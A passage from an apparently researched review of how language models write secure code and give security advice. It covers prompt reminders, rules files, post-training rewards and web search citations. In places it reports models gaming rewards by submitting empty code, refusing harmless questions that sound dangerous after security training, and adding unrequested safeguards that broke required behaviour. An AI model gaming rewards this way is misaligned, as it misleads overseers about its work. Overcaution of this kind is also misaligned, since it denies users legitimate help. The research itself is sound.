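Both results depend on the detector, which the authors' company makes, and its overflow check assumes 32-bit arithmetic. Suppose a program reserves memory for 2³⁰ + 1 four-byte numbers, a total of 4,294,967,300 bytes. That is too large for a 32-bit count, which wraps around to 4, so the program would reserve four bytes and then write far beyond them. But most current machines use 64 bits for memory sizes, so they get the right total. The overflow can still happen if the program does the multiplication in a smaller type first, but the lack of a check in the program alone doesn't prove that it will.

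This could explain part of the weak response to the reminder. If some of the flagged programs were safe on an ordinary machine, they needed no change. In the smaller test, six other analysis tools together caught only two of the 90 flaws that the detector reported as proved. Blain and Noiseux blame the tools, but some of those flaws may not exist on a 64-bit machine. At least some of the detector's findings were correct, since attacks succeeded against six of the seven examples that Blain and Noiseux chose to test, including a database query open to SQL injection.

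The five models in the reminder test were also older, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 4-point improvement is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### What a successful review proves

Recognising a flaw is easier than avoiding one, because a model asked to look for vulnerabilities has been given a reason to expect them, unlike a model asked to write a file reader. The review test also contained only programs that the detector considered flawed, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. Mistral Large scored 100% on 17 programs, but the experiment can't show whether it understood the flaws or would have called any program vulnerable.

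A fair test would include sound code and count false alarms. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, gave six general-purpose models a balanced mix of flawed and sound functions. The models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the sound ones. In C, the language of many of Cobalt's memory tasks, four of the six caught at least 95% of the flaws, but at least 42% of their alarms were false. The researchers were promoting their own security model, which had the fewest false alarms, but the problem they describe applies directly to the Cobalt result, where some of the 70 correct reviews probably reflect a general tendency to find fault.

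The survey *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured knowledge of secure coding by turning 456 published rules into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions covered what a rule means, when it applies and why breaking it is dangerous. Four systems averaged between 86% and 97% on each set of rules. Yet one of them, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, wrote code that was both working and secure in only 60.5% of 119 small tasks and 34.2% of the BaxBench web applications.

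Not all of the gap between answering questions and writing code concerns security. Only 52.6% of the model's web applications worked at all, and about two-thirds of those withstood the attacks. A model can know every relevant rule and still fail because its program doesn't start. The questions were also an easier type of task, since the right answer was often one of a few options. Knowledge still matters, because across ten models, those that knew the rules better tended to write better code.

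### General reminders and named flaws

BaxBench is a cleaner test of reminders because it runs attacks against finished programs. Vero and colleagues compared a plain request, a general reminder to follow good security practice, and a prompt that named every flaw the attacks target and told the model how to avoid it. An ordinary programmer could rarely write that last prompt, so its results show roughly the most that instructions can achieve.

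The general reminder considerably helped three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It did little for the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the others, shows why a safer program is not always a gain:

| Instruction to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 53.6% | 32.9% | 61% |
| General reminder | 45.5% | 34.5% | 76% |
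| Flaws named | 41.0% | 35.4% | 86% |

The reminders substantially raised the secure share in the last column, but a user would have received barely more usable programs because many programs stopped working. Some of the rise may have come from insecure programs that stopped working, rather than from insecure programs that were repaired.

The effect also depended on the application. For a forum and a logging service, the reminder turned mostly insecure results into mostly secure ones, so the models could write the protection but had not done so without it. Vero and colleagues suggest that the models may already hold much of the necessary knowledge. They also found that secure programs were on average only 5% longer than insecure ones, which makes a preference for short code less convincing as a general explanation, although the difference was 15% for the calculator described earlier.

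SusVibes, the test built from features in real Python projects, gave a less encouraging result. Zhao and colleagues already included a light security reminder in their standard instructions, so they have no figures for agents without one. They tested two stronger prompts on SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. One made the agent choose the likely types of flaw from a list before it started, and the other told it the correct type.

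| Instruction | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Light reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent picks the likely flaws | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Correct type of flaw named | 55.4% | 15.1% |

When the instruction named the type of flaw, about six more solutions out of 186 were secure, but nearly three-quarters of the working solutions still had the vulnerability. Inattention can't fully explain this, because the instruction had pointed out the danger. A category such as "broken access control" may be too broad for an agent to work out which check belongs in which file. When the agent chose the flaw types itself, it picked about seven per task and still often missed the right one.

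Newer agents do better on these tasks, as Endor Labs' rankings show, but those rankings don't isolate the effect of a security reminder. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) isolates it by comparing four recent models with and without one extra sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The benchmark has 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages.

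| Model | Working, without and with the sentence | Working and secure, without and with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |

This result is the strongest evidence that the models' defaults are at fault. The sentence didn't mention a specific flaw or fix, yet three models wrote secure code for many more tasks, with almost no loss of working code. Those three wrote secure code for about half of the tasks involving memory, where Cobalt's reminder had made no difference. The two studies used different tests and different models, so newer training may not explain all of that difference.

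Even with the sentence, the models still almost never prevented a program from revealing data it should withhold or from contacting addresses it should refuse. Wu and colleagues think the models lack secure-coding knowledge. The models could also have lacked information, because the right answer depends on what the application's owner considers private. The request didn't include this, and a careful programmer would ask about it.

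### When a review breaks the program

Patir and colleagues compared a reminder with asking the model to criticise and revise its own code. On the small tasks, using GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a reminder raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 60.5% to 72.3%, while self-criticism lowered it to 57.1%. Of the revised programs that still worked, 96% were secure, but the share that worked had dropped from 85% to 60%.

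In one case, the task required a particular encryption method. During its review, the model switched to a more modern one, and the program that had to decrypt the result could no longer read it. The change was reasonable as security advice, but the answer was wrong because it didn't meet the task's requirements, not because the model lacked security knowledge.

Running the same model as an agent, with access to files and a command line, worked much better. It produced working and secure code in 91.6% of the small tasks without extra security training. Patir and colleagues attribute this to better software construction. The agents received no results from the security tests, so they were not just fixing flaws that an attack had exposed. On complete web applications, however, the agent reached only 41.8%.

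### Standing instructions

Programmers can avoid repeating a reminder by putting it in a *rules file*, which a coding agent reads when it starts work. Few seem to use these files for security. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) found that security guidance made up about 4.4% of the instructions in files written for Cursor, a popular coding tool.

Adding a fixed paragraph of security requirements to the prompt can help. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and Codex each build 100 web applications twice, once with such a paragraph and once without. Scanners reported about a third fewer problems in the applications built with it, and serious findings in the agents' own code fell from 103 to 54. Much of the improvement came from browser security settings, which the agents tested by Ong and Vikati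 never added without being asked.

But the paragraph listed the remedies, including which password hashes to use, so the result is better evidence that agents can follow a checklist than that they already knew what was on it. The paragraph also led agents to add features. Some applications that had no users gained login components, and the number of outside software packages roughly doubled. Serious warnings about those packages rose from 198 to 344. These figures count scanner reports, not successful attacks, and a scanner can flag a package even if the application doesn't use the flawed part.

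Two smaller tests found less benefit. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes giving models specific security requirements for BaxBench tasks. With direct requests, the share of working programs that resisted attack rose from 65% without the requirements to 86% with them, but the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28. *CodeAssay* (2026) reports that a security prompt made programs longer for all seven models tested but did not consistently reduce static-analysis findings. Static analysis could have missed real improvements.

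Rules can also conflict with the task. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a one-page rules file and a series of small jobs. His checks found no real bugs with or without the file, so the test could not show a benefit. On hidden tests of whether the code worked, three agents' scores barely changed, but Codex's fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. One rule required a safeguard against processing the same request twice, while another required agents to do exactly what the task asked. Codex added the safeguard and failed the tests, which followed the task. With a neutral file of the same length, Codex passed every test, so the rules rather than the extra text caused the drop.

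### Reminders and written advice

These experiments all concern code, so they don't test whether asking a chatbot for current official guidance stops it from recommending scheduled password changes or treating HTTPS as proof that a site is honest.

The closest evidence on written answers comes from older models and is not encouraging. The truthfulness prompt in TruthfulQA mostly made GPT-3 decline to answer. In the study of technology-facilitated abuse, the chatbots often left out safety warnings even though they were told to put safety first.

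Researchers could easily test this directly by asking "How often should I change my passwords?" many times, with and without a request for current official guidance, and with web search turned off so that the answers come from the model itself. They would need to include questions where the common advice is still correct, to check that asking for official guidance doesn't simply make the model contradict familiar advice. They would also need to read the model's reasons, because official bodies once recommended scheduled password changes, and a model asked for official guidance could confidently cite a rule that NIST has withdrawn.

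## Does post-training correct inherited errors or entrench them?

Post-training can make insecure coding habits better or worse, depending on what it rewards. In one experiment, a model rewarded only for passing functional tests almost stopped writing safe database queries. When it was also rewarded for security, an analysis tool found no unsafe queries. Training aimed at security usually reduces the kinds of flaw it covers, but other teams have often found that it also breaks working programs. There is much less evidence on written advice. Ordinary post-training doesn't seem to make models repeat popular misconceptions more often, but the studies that tested this didn't cover security.

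### How training changes a habit

Suppose again that a base model recommends scheduled password changes 80% of the time. Post-training usually starts with worked examples of good replies, and the model learns from these much as it learned from web pages. Examples that follow current guidance against scheduled changes make it recommend them less often, while examples that repeat the 90-day rule make it recommend them more often. Most examples are about something else and do neither. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) estimates that only about 0.7% of a standard set of coding instructions can lead a model to write a known type of flaw.

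Next, people (or a model standing in for them) compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. Let *s* be the share of comparisons in which they choose the old password advice over the new. In a common form of this training, the ideal result is

new odds = old odds × (*s* / (1 − *s*))ᵏ

The odds are the probability of the old advice divided by the probability of the new advice, so they start at 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The exponent *k* is larger when training lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour.

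| Share of comparisons won by the old advice | Old advice after training, *k* = 1 | Old advice after training, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 42% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 90% | 96% |

Post-training entrenches old advice if raters prefer it in more than half of their comparisons. Even if they choose the current rule 70% of the time, the model may still give the old one in most of its replies. Experts can also choose wrongly, as the 2019 ratings of NIST's newer advice showed. Raters who don't know the current rule may also choose the reply that is longer or sounds more certain.

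In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and software scores the attempts. For code, the score often comes from functional tests. A database query open to SQL injection returns the same rows as a safe one when the input is harmless, so tests that use only harmless input give both full marks.

### Rewarding only working code

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, measured what happens in that case. They trained Qwen coding models on 339 tasks that involved database queries and tested them on 85 others. Functional tests checked whether each program worked, and the researchers' own analysis tool looked for SQL injection. Only the reward differed between the trained versions. These are the results for the model with 7 billion parameters:

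| Reward during training | Working | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Functional tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Security only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

When functional tests were the only reward, the number of secure answers fell from 75 to 5. Two smaller models also lost most of their security. Yao and colleagues don't explain the size of the drop, but pasting the user's text straight into the query may have been the easiest way to get the right rows. On a second set of tasks covering 17 types of flaw, the same reward lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's security score only from 39% to 35%.

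The combined reward averages the two scores, so a working query that is vulnerable to injection gets half the reward of a safe one. The perfect security scores are less certain than they look, because the tool that graded the final programs also supplied the reward during training. This problem doesn't affect the collapse of the model trained only on functional tests, because its reward didn't include the tool's results.

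This is the clearest evidence that post-training can make an insecure habit worse, because the researchers changed only the reward. But the models were small and were trained on a few hundred similar tasks. Commercial models are trained on far more varied tasks, so such a steep fall is less likely in them.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Ordinary tuning on worked examples had a milder and more favourable effect. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) compared six open models before and after such tuning. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 60 tasks. The researchers discarded any that would not parse or compile, then used static analysis to check the rest for the flaw that the task was likely to produce. The last column gives the results for their own method, SafeCoder, which adds security examples to the ordinary ones.

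| Model | Base model | After ordinary tuning | After tuning with SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% |
| Phi-2 | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% |

After ordinary tuning, the share of secure programs rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for all six models, although nobody had chosen the tuning examples for security. He et al. emphasise how insecure the models remained, which is fair, since at least 30% of their programs still had the security flaw. But the result also counts against the idea that ordinary worked examples entrench bad habits.

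The last three models in the table learned from people's conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots, so they could have inherited the chatbots' mistakes. Their code became slightly safer overall, though the experiment can't show whether they picked up particular flaws.

Tuning may do little to stop a model from following bad examples in its context. In *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), base models adopted insecure suggestions from the surrounding text 86.5% of the time, and tuned models did so 84.5% of the time.

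These comparisons cover small models. He and colleagues also used only worked examples, so their results can't show what preference ratings or reinforcement learning would have added.

### Learning from corrected code

SafeCoder developed out of SVEN, a method from *Large Language Models for Code* (2023). SVEN leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small trained component that shifts the model's output towards secure code. When He and colleagues adapted SVEN to tuned models, the settings that gave the most secure code tended to produce less working code.

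SafeCoder trains on pairs of programs that do the same job, one with a flaw and one without, and learns only from the parts that differ. In one pair, the flawed program creates an encryption key of 1,024 bits and the corrected one uses the recommended minimum of 2,048. For those parts, the training minimises

−log P(secure choice) − log(1 − P(insecure choice))

If the model gives 1,024 a probability of 0.8 and 2,048 a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 3.2. If the probabilities shift to 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.2. In pretraining, the model did best by matching how often each version appeared. Here the penalty keeps falling as the model gives the insecure choice a lower probability, however common that choice was on the web.

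Good pairs are hard to find. He and colleagues searched 145 million code changes on GitHub and found 465 usable pairs, to which they added those collected for SVEN. On types of flaw missing from the pairs, one of four models improved by about ten points after training, one got four points worse, and the other two hardly changed. SafeCoder seems to have taught particular fixes more than secure coding in general.

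Xu, Su and colleagues overcame the shortage by making training data from each model's own mistakes. They wrote tasks likely to provoke a flaw, collected the flawed answers, then told the same model what was wrong and asked it to repair them. They used static analysis to identify the successful repairs and trained the model to prefer the repaired versions. This cut the share of vulnerable code from 52% to 26% for CodeLlama-7B and from 51% to 33% for Phi-3-mini. Both models' scores on ordinary programming tests rose slightly.

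That balance depended on a second set of comparisons, which trained the model to prefer normal code for normal tasks. Without enough of them, a model can add safeguards where they don't belong. When Xu, Su and colleagues used a tenth of these comparisons, the share of vulnerable code fell to about 6%, but the model's score on ordinary tasks dropped to 15%. With three-tenths, the model scored 42% on ordinary tasks, and 28% of its code was vulnerable.

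Examples written by other models can also help. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) reports that tuning CodeLlama-7B on secure programs written by a language model raised its share of secure code from 47.6% to 69.8%. Adding vulnerable programs for contrast gave a smaller rise, to about 64%. He and colleagues had found the opposite with SafeCoder, which lost 5 to 11 points when they removed the penalty for insecure choices. The value of showing a model bad code probably depends on how clearly the training marks it as bad. Researchers have also found that fine-tuning a model on deliberately insecure code can change its behaviour well beyond code.

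### Rewarding security

More recent methods let the model write its own programs and reward the secure ones. This creates a loophole, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities. When Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone in early experiments, their model learned to submit empty code or only comments.

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, ran into the same problem and gave full marks only to answers that contained secure code. (A refusal earned 0.8, since it is better than a vulnerable program.) Their training has two stages. The model first studies worked examples that recall the relevant rule before answering, such as using the safe loader for the YAML files discussed earlier. It then practises on a much larger set of tasks, with rewards for secure code, working code and answering harmless questions. They tested a model with 14 billion parameters after each stage:

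| Test | Before | After learning the rules | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec, secure code | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CyberSecEval, secure code | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CWEval (Python), working and secure code | 48% | 52% | 52% |
| HumanEval+, ordinary programming | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |

The improvement was very large on CodeLMSec and very small on CWEval, the only security test in the table that also requires the program to work. Every CWEval score in the paper is a multiple of four, which suggests that the test had 25 tasks and that the model solved only one more.

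In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to protect working code by rewarding programs that stayed close in length and structure to the model's original answer. A second model judged whether each program was secure. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average security score rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, while the score for working code fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. A combined score, which credits secure code only to the extent that it works, rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. The gain is modest, but the method did much less damage than the two older methods in the same test.

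Wu, Du and colleagues conclude that models already have the knowledge to write secure code and that the right reward is enough to bring it out. Xu, Su and colleagues' models could indeed repair flaws once these were identified, and models often detect flaws when reviewing code. But the judge was trained on labelled vulnerabilities and a stronger model's explanations of flaws, so its verdicts could also have supplied new information. In tests on known examples, about four in ten of its alarms were false.

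Some methods also improve results on unfamiliar flaws, which supports the idea of hidden knowledge. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) describes a method that corrects individual decisions within a program. It raised one model's security pass rate from 57.0% to 75.8% and reduced vulnerabilities by 32% in types of flaw left out of training. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, also reward small pieces of code instead of whole programs, and report substantially fewer vulnerabilities.

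### What other teams found

Developers usually report better results for their own methods than other people do. The table compares CWEval scores before and after training for three of these methods, on models with about 14 billion parameters. Each score is the percentage of code that both works and is secure.

| Method | Tested by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | *SoK* | 41% | 40% |
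| SafeCoder | Liu, Diwan and colleagues | 48% | 20% |
| ProSec | Liu, Diwan and colleagues | 48% | 56% |
| PurpCode | Liu, Diwan and colleagues, its developers | 48% | 52% |
| PurpCode | *SoK* | 41% | 30% |

The PurpCode team used only the Python tasks, while the *SoK* survey used all five languages. PurpCode's training focused on Python, which may explain some of the disagreement about PurpCode. SafeCoder's poor result in the PurpCode team's test came with a sharp rise in refusals. The trained model answered 23% of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, down from 87%. When Wu, Du and colleagues ran CWEval on three smaller models, SafeCoder and ProSec each lowered the combined score on all three.

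The survey's results were a little better on complete web applications. The share that were both working and secure rose from 3.8% to 8.4% with SafeCoder and to 4.6% with PurpCode.

Security training can make a model worse at writing working code for security tasks, and tests of general programming can miss this. Xu, Su and colleagues reported that ProSec did not make models less useful, but they measured usefulness on general exercises. Wu, Du and colleagues scored whether code worked on the security tasks, partly using a language model as the judge. After ProSec training, CodeLlama-7B still solved 26% of one general set on the first attempt, but its score for working code on the security tasks fell from 39% to 21%.

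*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (2025) checked four security techniques by testing the same programs for both security and functionality. It also found that the techniques often gained security by losing functionality, and that many left the model worse overall. CodeQL, the static analysis tool used for many of the earlier results, missed several vulnerabilities in this study.

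A model can also learn to add a safeguard without learning what the safeguard must prevent. In one of the survey's tasks, a program puts a visitor's text into the header of a web response, where a line break would let an attacker add their own lines. The SafeCoder model added a check, but it tested whether the text used a valid character encoding. Line breaks are valid in that encoding, so the attack still worked.

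Security training can therefore override insecure coding patterns that models learned from the web, at least for familiar types of flaw. The best evidence is the large fall in flaws that static analysis can detect. The evidence that this training gives programmers more code they can safely use is much weaker.

### Training or thinking time?

Results from released models weakly suggest that newer post-training helps. In July 2026, Veracode found that reasoning models averaged 56% on its security test, compared with 51% for others. The gap was much wider within the GPT-5 family. According to Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), GPT-5 scored 70% and GPT-5 Mini 72%, while GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 52%. On 80 tasks, GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat differ by about 14.

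Veracode suggests that the extra reasoning works like an internal code review. The comparison can't establish this, because the two are separate models that may differ in training as well as in reasoning time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model and a deeper reasoning model, with software that chooses between them.

OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o4-mini scored 59%, the same as GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason. Setting o4-mini to think harder didn't change its score. This suggests that thinking time alone is not enough and that a change in training is the likelier reason for GPT-5's improvement, though longer thinking might help only once a model has learned to consider security.

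Veracode offers two guesses about what OpenAI changed. OpenAI may have trained its models for hacking challenges, since it reports their scores on them, or its examples of good reasoning may have included secure code or discussed security well. Neither guess has direct evidence, and GPT-5.6 Sol's large gain in hacking skill came with only a small gain on Veracode's test.

A better experiment would vary thinking time and training one at a time. Researchers could vary thinking time with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored 65% and lets users choose how much it reasons. They would need more than 80 tasks to detect a small effect.

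Companies also add protections outside the model. In February 2023, GitHub announced a system that filters insecure patterns out of Copilot's suggestions, but published no evaluation of it. Veracode points to the security prompt behind a review command in Anthropic's Claude Code, and to OpenAI's Codex Security. Such tools can make a product safer even if the underlying model still makes the same errors.

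### Evidence on written advice

No functional test can show whether a password recommendation is sound, so training a model to give advice depends more on worked examples and on the judgement of whoever rates the replies.

He and colleagues made the closest comparison of base and tuned models, using a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the test of popular errors. Ordinary tuning raised the scores of all six of their models, but by only 0.1 to 3.2 percentage points. Adding SafeCoder made no consistent difference. The preference-trained InstructGPT had also scored higher than the original GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. These results suggest that post-training slightly corrects inherited errors, but the test covers popular errors in general, so a model could improve on it while still recommending scheduled password changes.

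Training models to write secure code provides little evidence about how post-training affects their security advice. Liu, Diwan and colleagues tested their model on 624 conversations about basic security, and the share of acceptable replies rose from 97.9% to 98.2%. But the grading model checked only for refusals and for irrelevant or unsafe replies, and did not compare the facts with an authoritative source, so poor advice such as changing every password each quarter might well have passed.

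Comparing successive versions of commercial chatbots doesn't settle the question either. HelpBench found little change between most versions, and companies may change the pretraining data and the post-training at the same time. Apart from the small improvement on popular errors, there is no good evidence that post-training corrects or entrenches inherited errors in advice.

The missing experiment is to ask the same model a set of security questions before and after each stage of post-training. Olmo 3 would suit this, since its intermediate versions and training data are public. Researchers could use the 122 misconceptions from 2023, mixed with true statements. Every version would need the same few neutral examples in its prompt, because a base model doesn't reliably answer questions without them. Comparing the probabilities each version assigns to the old and new advice would also be better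 than relying on one reply.

If the old password rule became more likely after training on the worked examples, researchers could search those examples for it. If it became more likely after the preference stage, they could check which replies the raters had chosen. They could also have the same versions of the model write programs, then test whether the programs work and whether they resist attacks. This would add to existing comparisons of base and tuned models on code, which mostly use small, older models and rarely check whether secure programs work.

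## Does searching the web at answer time correct the errors or bring them back?

Searching the web can correct a model's errors or bring them back. It can give the model a password rule published after its training, or fill the prompt with a VPN company's sales copy when the model would have answered better without it. No published study appears to have compared the same model's security advice with search on and off. Evidence from other kinds of advice suggests that search helps when it finds an official source and does little when the results are mostly marketing.

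### From question to answer

Chatbots that search use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds text on the subject and adds it to the model's prompt. If someone asks "How often should I change my passwords?", the process is roughly this:

1. The model rewrites the question as one or more search queries, a step that *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) describes as standard. One query might be "recommended password change frequency".
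2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages. Some companies use an existing engine, while Perplexity has built its own crawler, index and ranking system, according to *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025).
3. The software selects some of the pages, or passages from them, and puts them in the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer, usually with links to some of the pages.

Old advice can enter the answer at any of these steps. The wording of the query above implies that passwords need changing at some frequency, so the search may favour pages that recommend a schedule. NIST's page may rank too low for the software to select it. Even with that page in the prompt, the model may still write the old rule it learned in training.

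The best-known system of this kind is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of all the searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 84.3% of those that began with "how". They split the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compared each with the pages it cited. The pages supported 89% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%. Most of the remaining claims did not appear in the cited pages.

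An overview therefore mostly repeats what its sources contain, so an error in those sources is likely to reach the reader. Readers could check the links, but they rarely click them, according to *User First Intelligence* (2026).

### Repairs and new mistakes

Whether search helps depends partly on how good the model was without it. Suppose that search repairs half of a model's wrong answers and spoils a tenth of its right ones. (Both rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for security advice.) For 1,000 questions, the result would be:

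| Wrong answers without search | Repaired | Spoiled | Wrong answers with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 70 | 220 |
| 50 | 25 | 95 | 120 |

The same search helps the weaker model but more than doubles the stronger model's errors. A model that already rejects the HTTPS myth gains little from looking it up. Search could help it much more with questions about menus and settings, which change after training and caused the most errors in the 2024 study of 900 questions.

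The closest measured case of official pages competing with marketing comes from *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), which compares the sources a model cited when it searched the web to recommend local services. For nursing homes, 35.8% of citations led to government sites, mostly Medicare's public ratings, and the model recommended homes with better quality ratings when it searched than when it didn't. For doctors, only 0.3% of citations led to government sites. The answers relied on hospital marketing and appointment-booking pages, and searching had no discernible effect on the quality of the doctors recommended.

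This is an association, because the cited page may not be the one that determined the answer. Still, security questions probably divide the same way. A question about password rules has an official answer that a search can find, like the Medicare ratings. "Which VPN should I buy?" has no official answer, and many of the pages that address it come from companies that earn money from the choice.

Recent tests of security advice don't show whether web search corrects errors or brings them back. The commercial models that Kim and colleagues tested had web search switched on, so their scores don't separate what came from training from what came from search. Meiklejohn and colleagues used default settings and did not compare answers with and without search. They report that their experts rarely relied on advice from Reddit when writing the rubrics, because it was of limited use and accuracy. A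 search tool that retrieves Reddit threads would therefore often draw on material the experts had chosen not to use.

### Which pages do AI tools cite?

The websites cited in AI Overviews were more credible than the ordinary results beside them, according to Xu and colleagues. The cited sites averaged 0.732 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.611 for the first page of results. The gap was smaller in technology, the category nearest to security, at 0.629 against 0.545, and that comparison rests on only 86 overviews. Nearly 30% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of results.

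These scores are of little use for judging security marketing, because they come from ratings of news sites and about 40% of the links in the overviews had no score. Most of the unscored links led to social platforms or companies' own websites, so a VPN seller's blog would usually be left out of the comparison. About half of the searches were about sport. At least 50.6% of the cited pages carried display advertising, but newspapers carry it too, so this figure doesn't show how many pages were SEO-driven.

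Health questions are a better stand-in for security questions, since people ask both to decide what to do, and they gave the opposite result. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that commercial health publishers appeared more often as sources in AI Overviews than in ordinary Google results, while government health services and academic health systems appeared less often. The overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five. The comparison is slightly uneven because the study took only five ordinary results per question but every source in the overview.

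Whether web search improves answers to product questions depends on what counts as commercial. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) sorts pages into brands' own pages, third-party pages about brands, and social media. For software, 74.2% of the pages in AI search came from third parties and 25.8% from brands, whereas Google leaned towards the vendors' own sites. But third parties can still earn commission on the products they cover. Most of the product reviews in the earlier study of search engines contained affiliate links, and a "best VPN" list on such a site would count as third-party content under this classification.

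Figures from XFunnel, a marketing firm, look worse partly because it grouped pages differently. It counted citations by ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Perplexity for 12 weeks, and Search Engine Journal reports that "product content" made up 46% to 70% of them. That category included comparisons and "best of" lists as well as vendors' pages. News and research each made up 5% to 16%. The firm's audience is marketers, and the mix of questions could account for much of the result, so the figures are weak evidence about security advice.

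The tools also differ considerably in the sources they cite. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), AI Overviews and ordinary Google results shared 68 of their 100 most-cited domains, but OpenAI's search model shared only about a quarter of its top 100 with either. OpenAI's model took almost none of its citations from social media and 27.3% from encyclopaedias and other reference works, compared with about 10% from reference works for both Google systems.

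Rankings of the tools depend on the measure. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) puts Perplexity first, with 86% of its sources credible and 0.7% not credible, on topics that included the war in Ukraine. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, found Perplexity's sources the least neutral of the 12 systems they tested. They scored 3,996 cited pages for 100 questions, 20 of them about shopping, and GPT-5's sources came out best overall. An AI search tool from the company Gensee did very well on relevance but less well on authority. (One of the five researchers is also affiliated with Gensee.)

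SourceBench also rates freshness, which matters most for withdrawn password rules, but its automatic grader was least reliable on this measure. On a five-point scale, its freshness scores differed from human graders' by an average of 0.91 points, compared with about half a point on most other measures.

Search can also return advice that another model wrote. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a detection tool classified as AI-generated about 16% of the unique sources that four AI search engines cited for 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. If the same happens with security, a chatbot could find a web page that repeats a model's earlier mistake and treat it as independent evidence. Detection tools make errors, though, and an AI-written page may be correct.

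None of these audits appears to have counted SEO-driven pages in answers about security, and their findings may become outdated. Publishers and marketers now write pages in the hope that AI tools will cite them, as they have long written pages to rank in search, so a government registry that has little competition for citations today could face more.

### Do models notice an unreliable page?

Models can tell good sources from bad ones but often fail to act on the difference. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested this with questions whose answers appeared on only one page in the prompt, a dubious one.

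Researchers invented 600 agencies, crimes and disasters so that no model could already know about them. They gave each model one untrustworthy text, such as fan fiction, along with 15 irrelevant pages and an instruction to ignore sources that were not clearly trustworthy. The only response they accepted was declining to answer. Every model repeated the dubious claim more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always, although all of them could identify the better sources when asked.

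The models did much better when a reliable text contradicted the dubious one, and those that reasoned before answering did best. This suggests that including one sound page in the prompt helps a lot. But an encyclopaedia is easy to tell from fan fiction. When Ahdritz and Kleiman used pairs of real news articles, similar in style but from reliable and unreliable outlets, the models generally did worse. A polished vendor guide resembles official guidance at least as closely as those articles resemble each other. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are also old.

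*Whose Facts Win?* separates source from style by putting conflicting facts in identical tables. The 13 open-weight models generally preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Repeating the weaker source's table could reverse this preference. The models responded to the repeated text rather than the number of supporters. They followed two social media users who backed the same claim in separate tables, but favored the government's claim when both users were named above a single table.

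Search results could easily recreate the harmful version of this test. If nine retrieved articles repeat the 90-day password rule and one NIST page contradicts it, the old rule appears nine times in the model's context. The effect may be weaker than with identical tables, because real articles vary in wording.

Other features of a page can count for more than its reliability:

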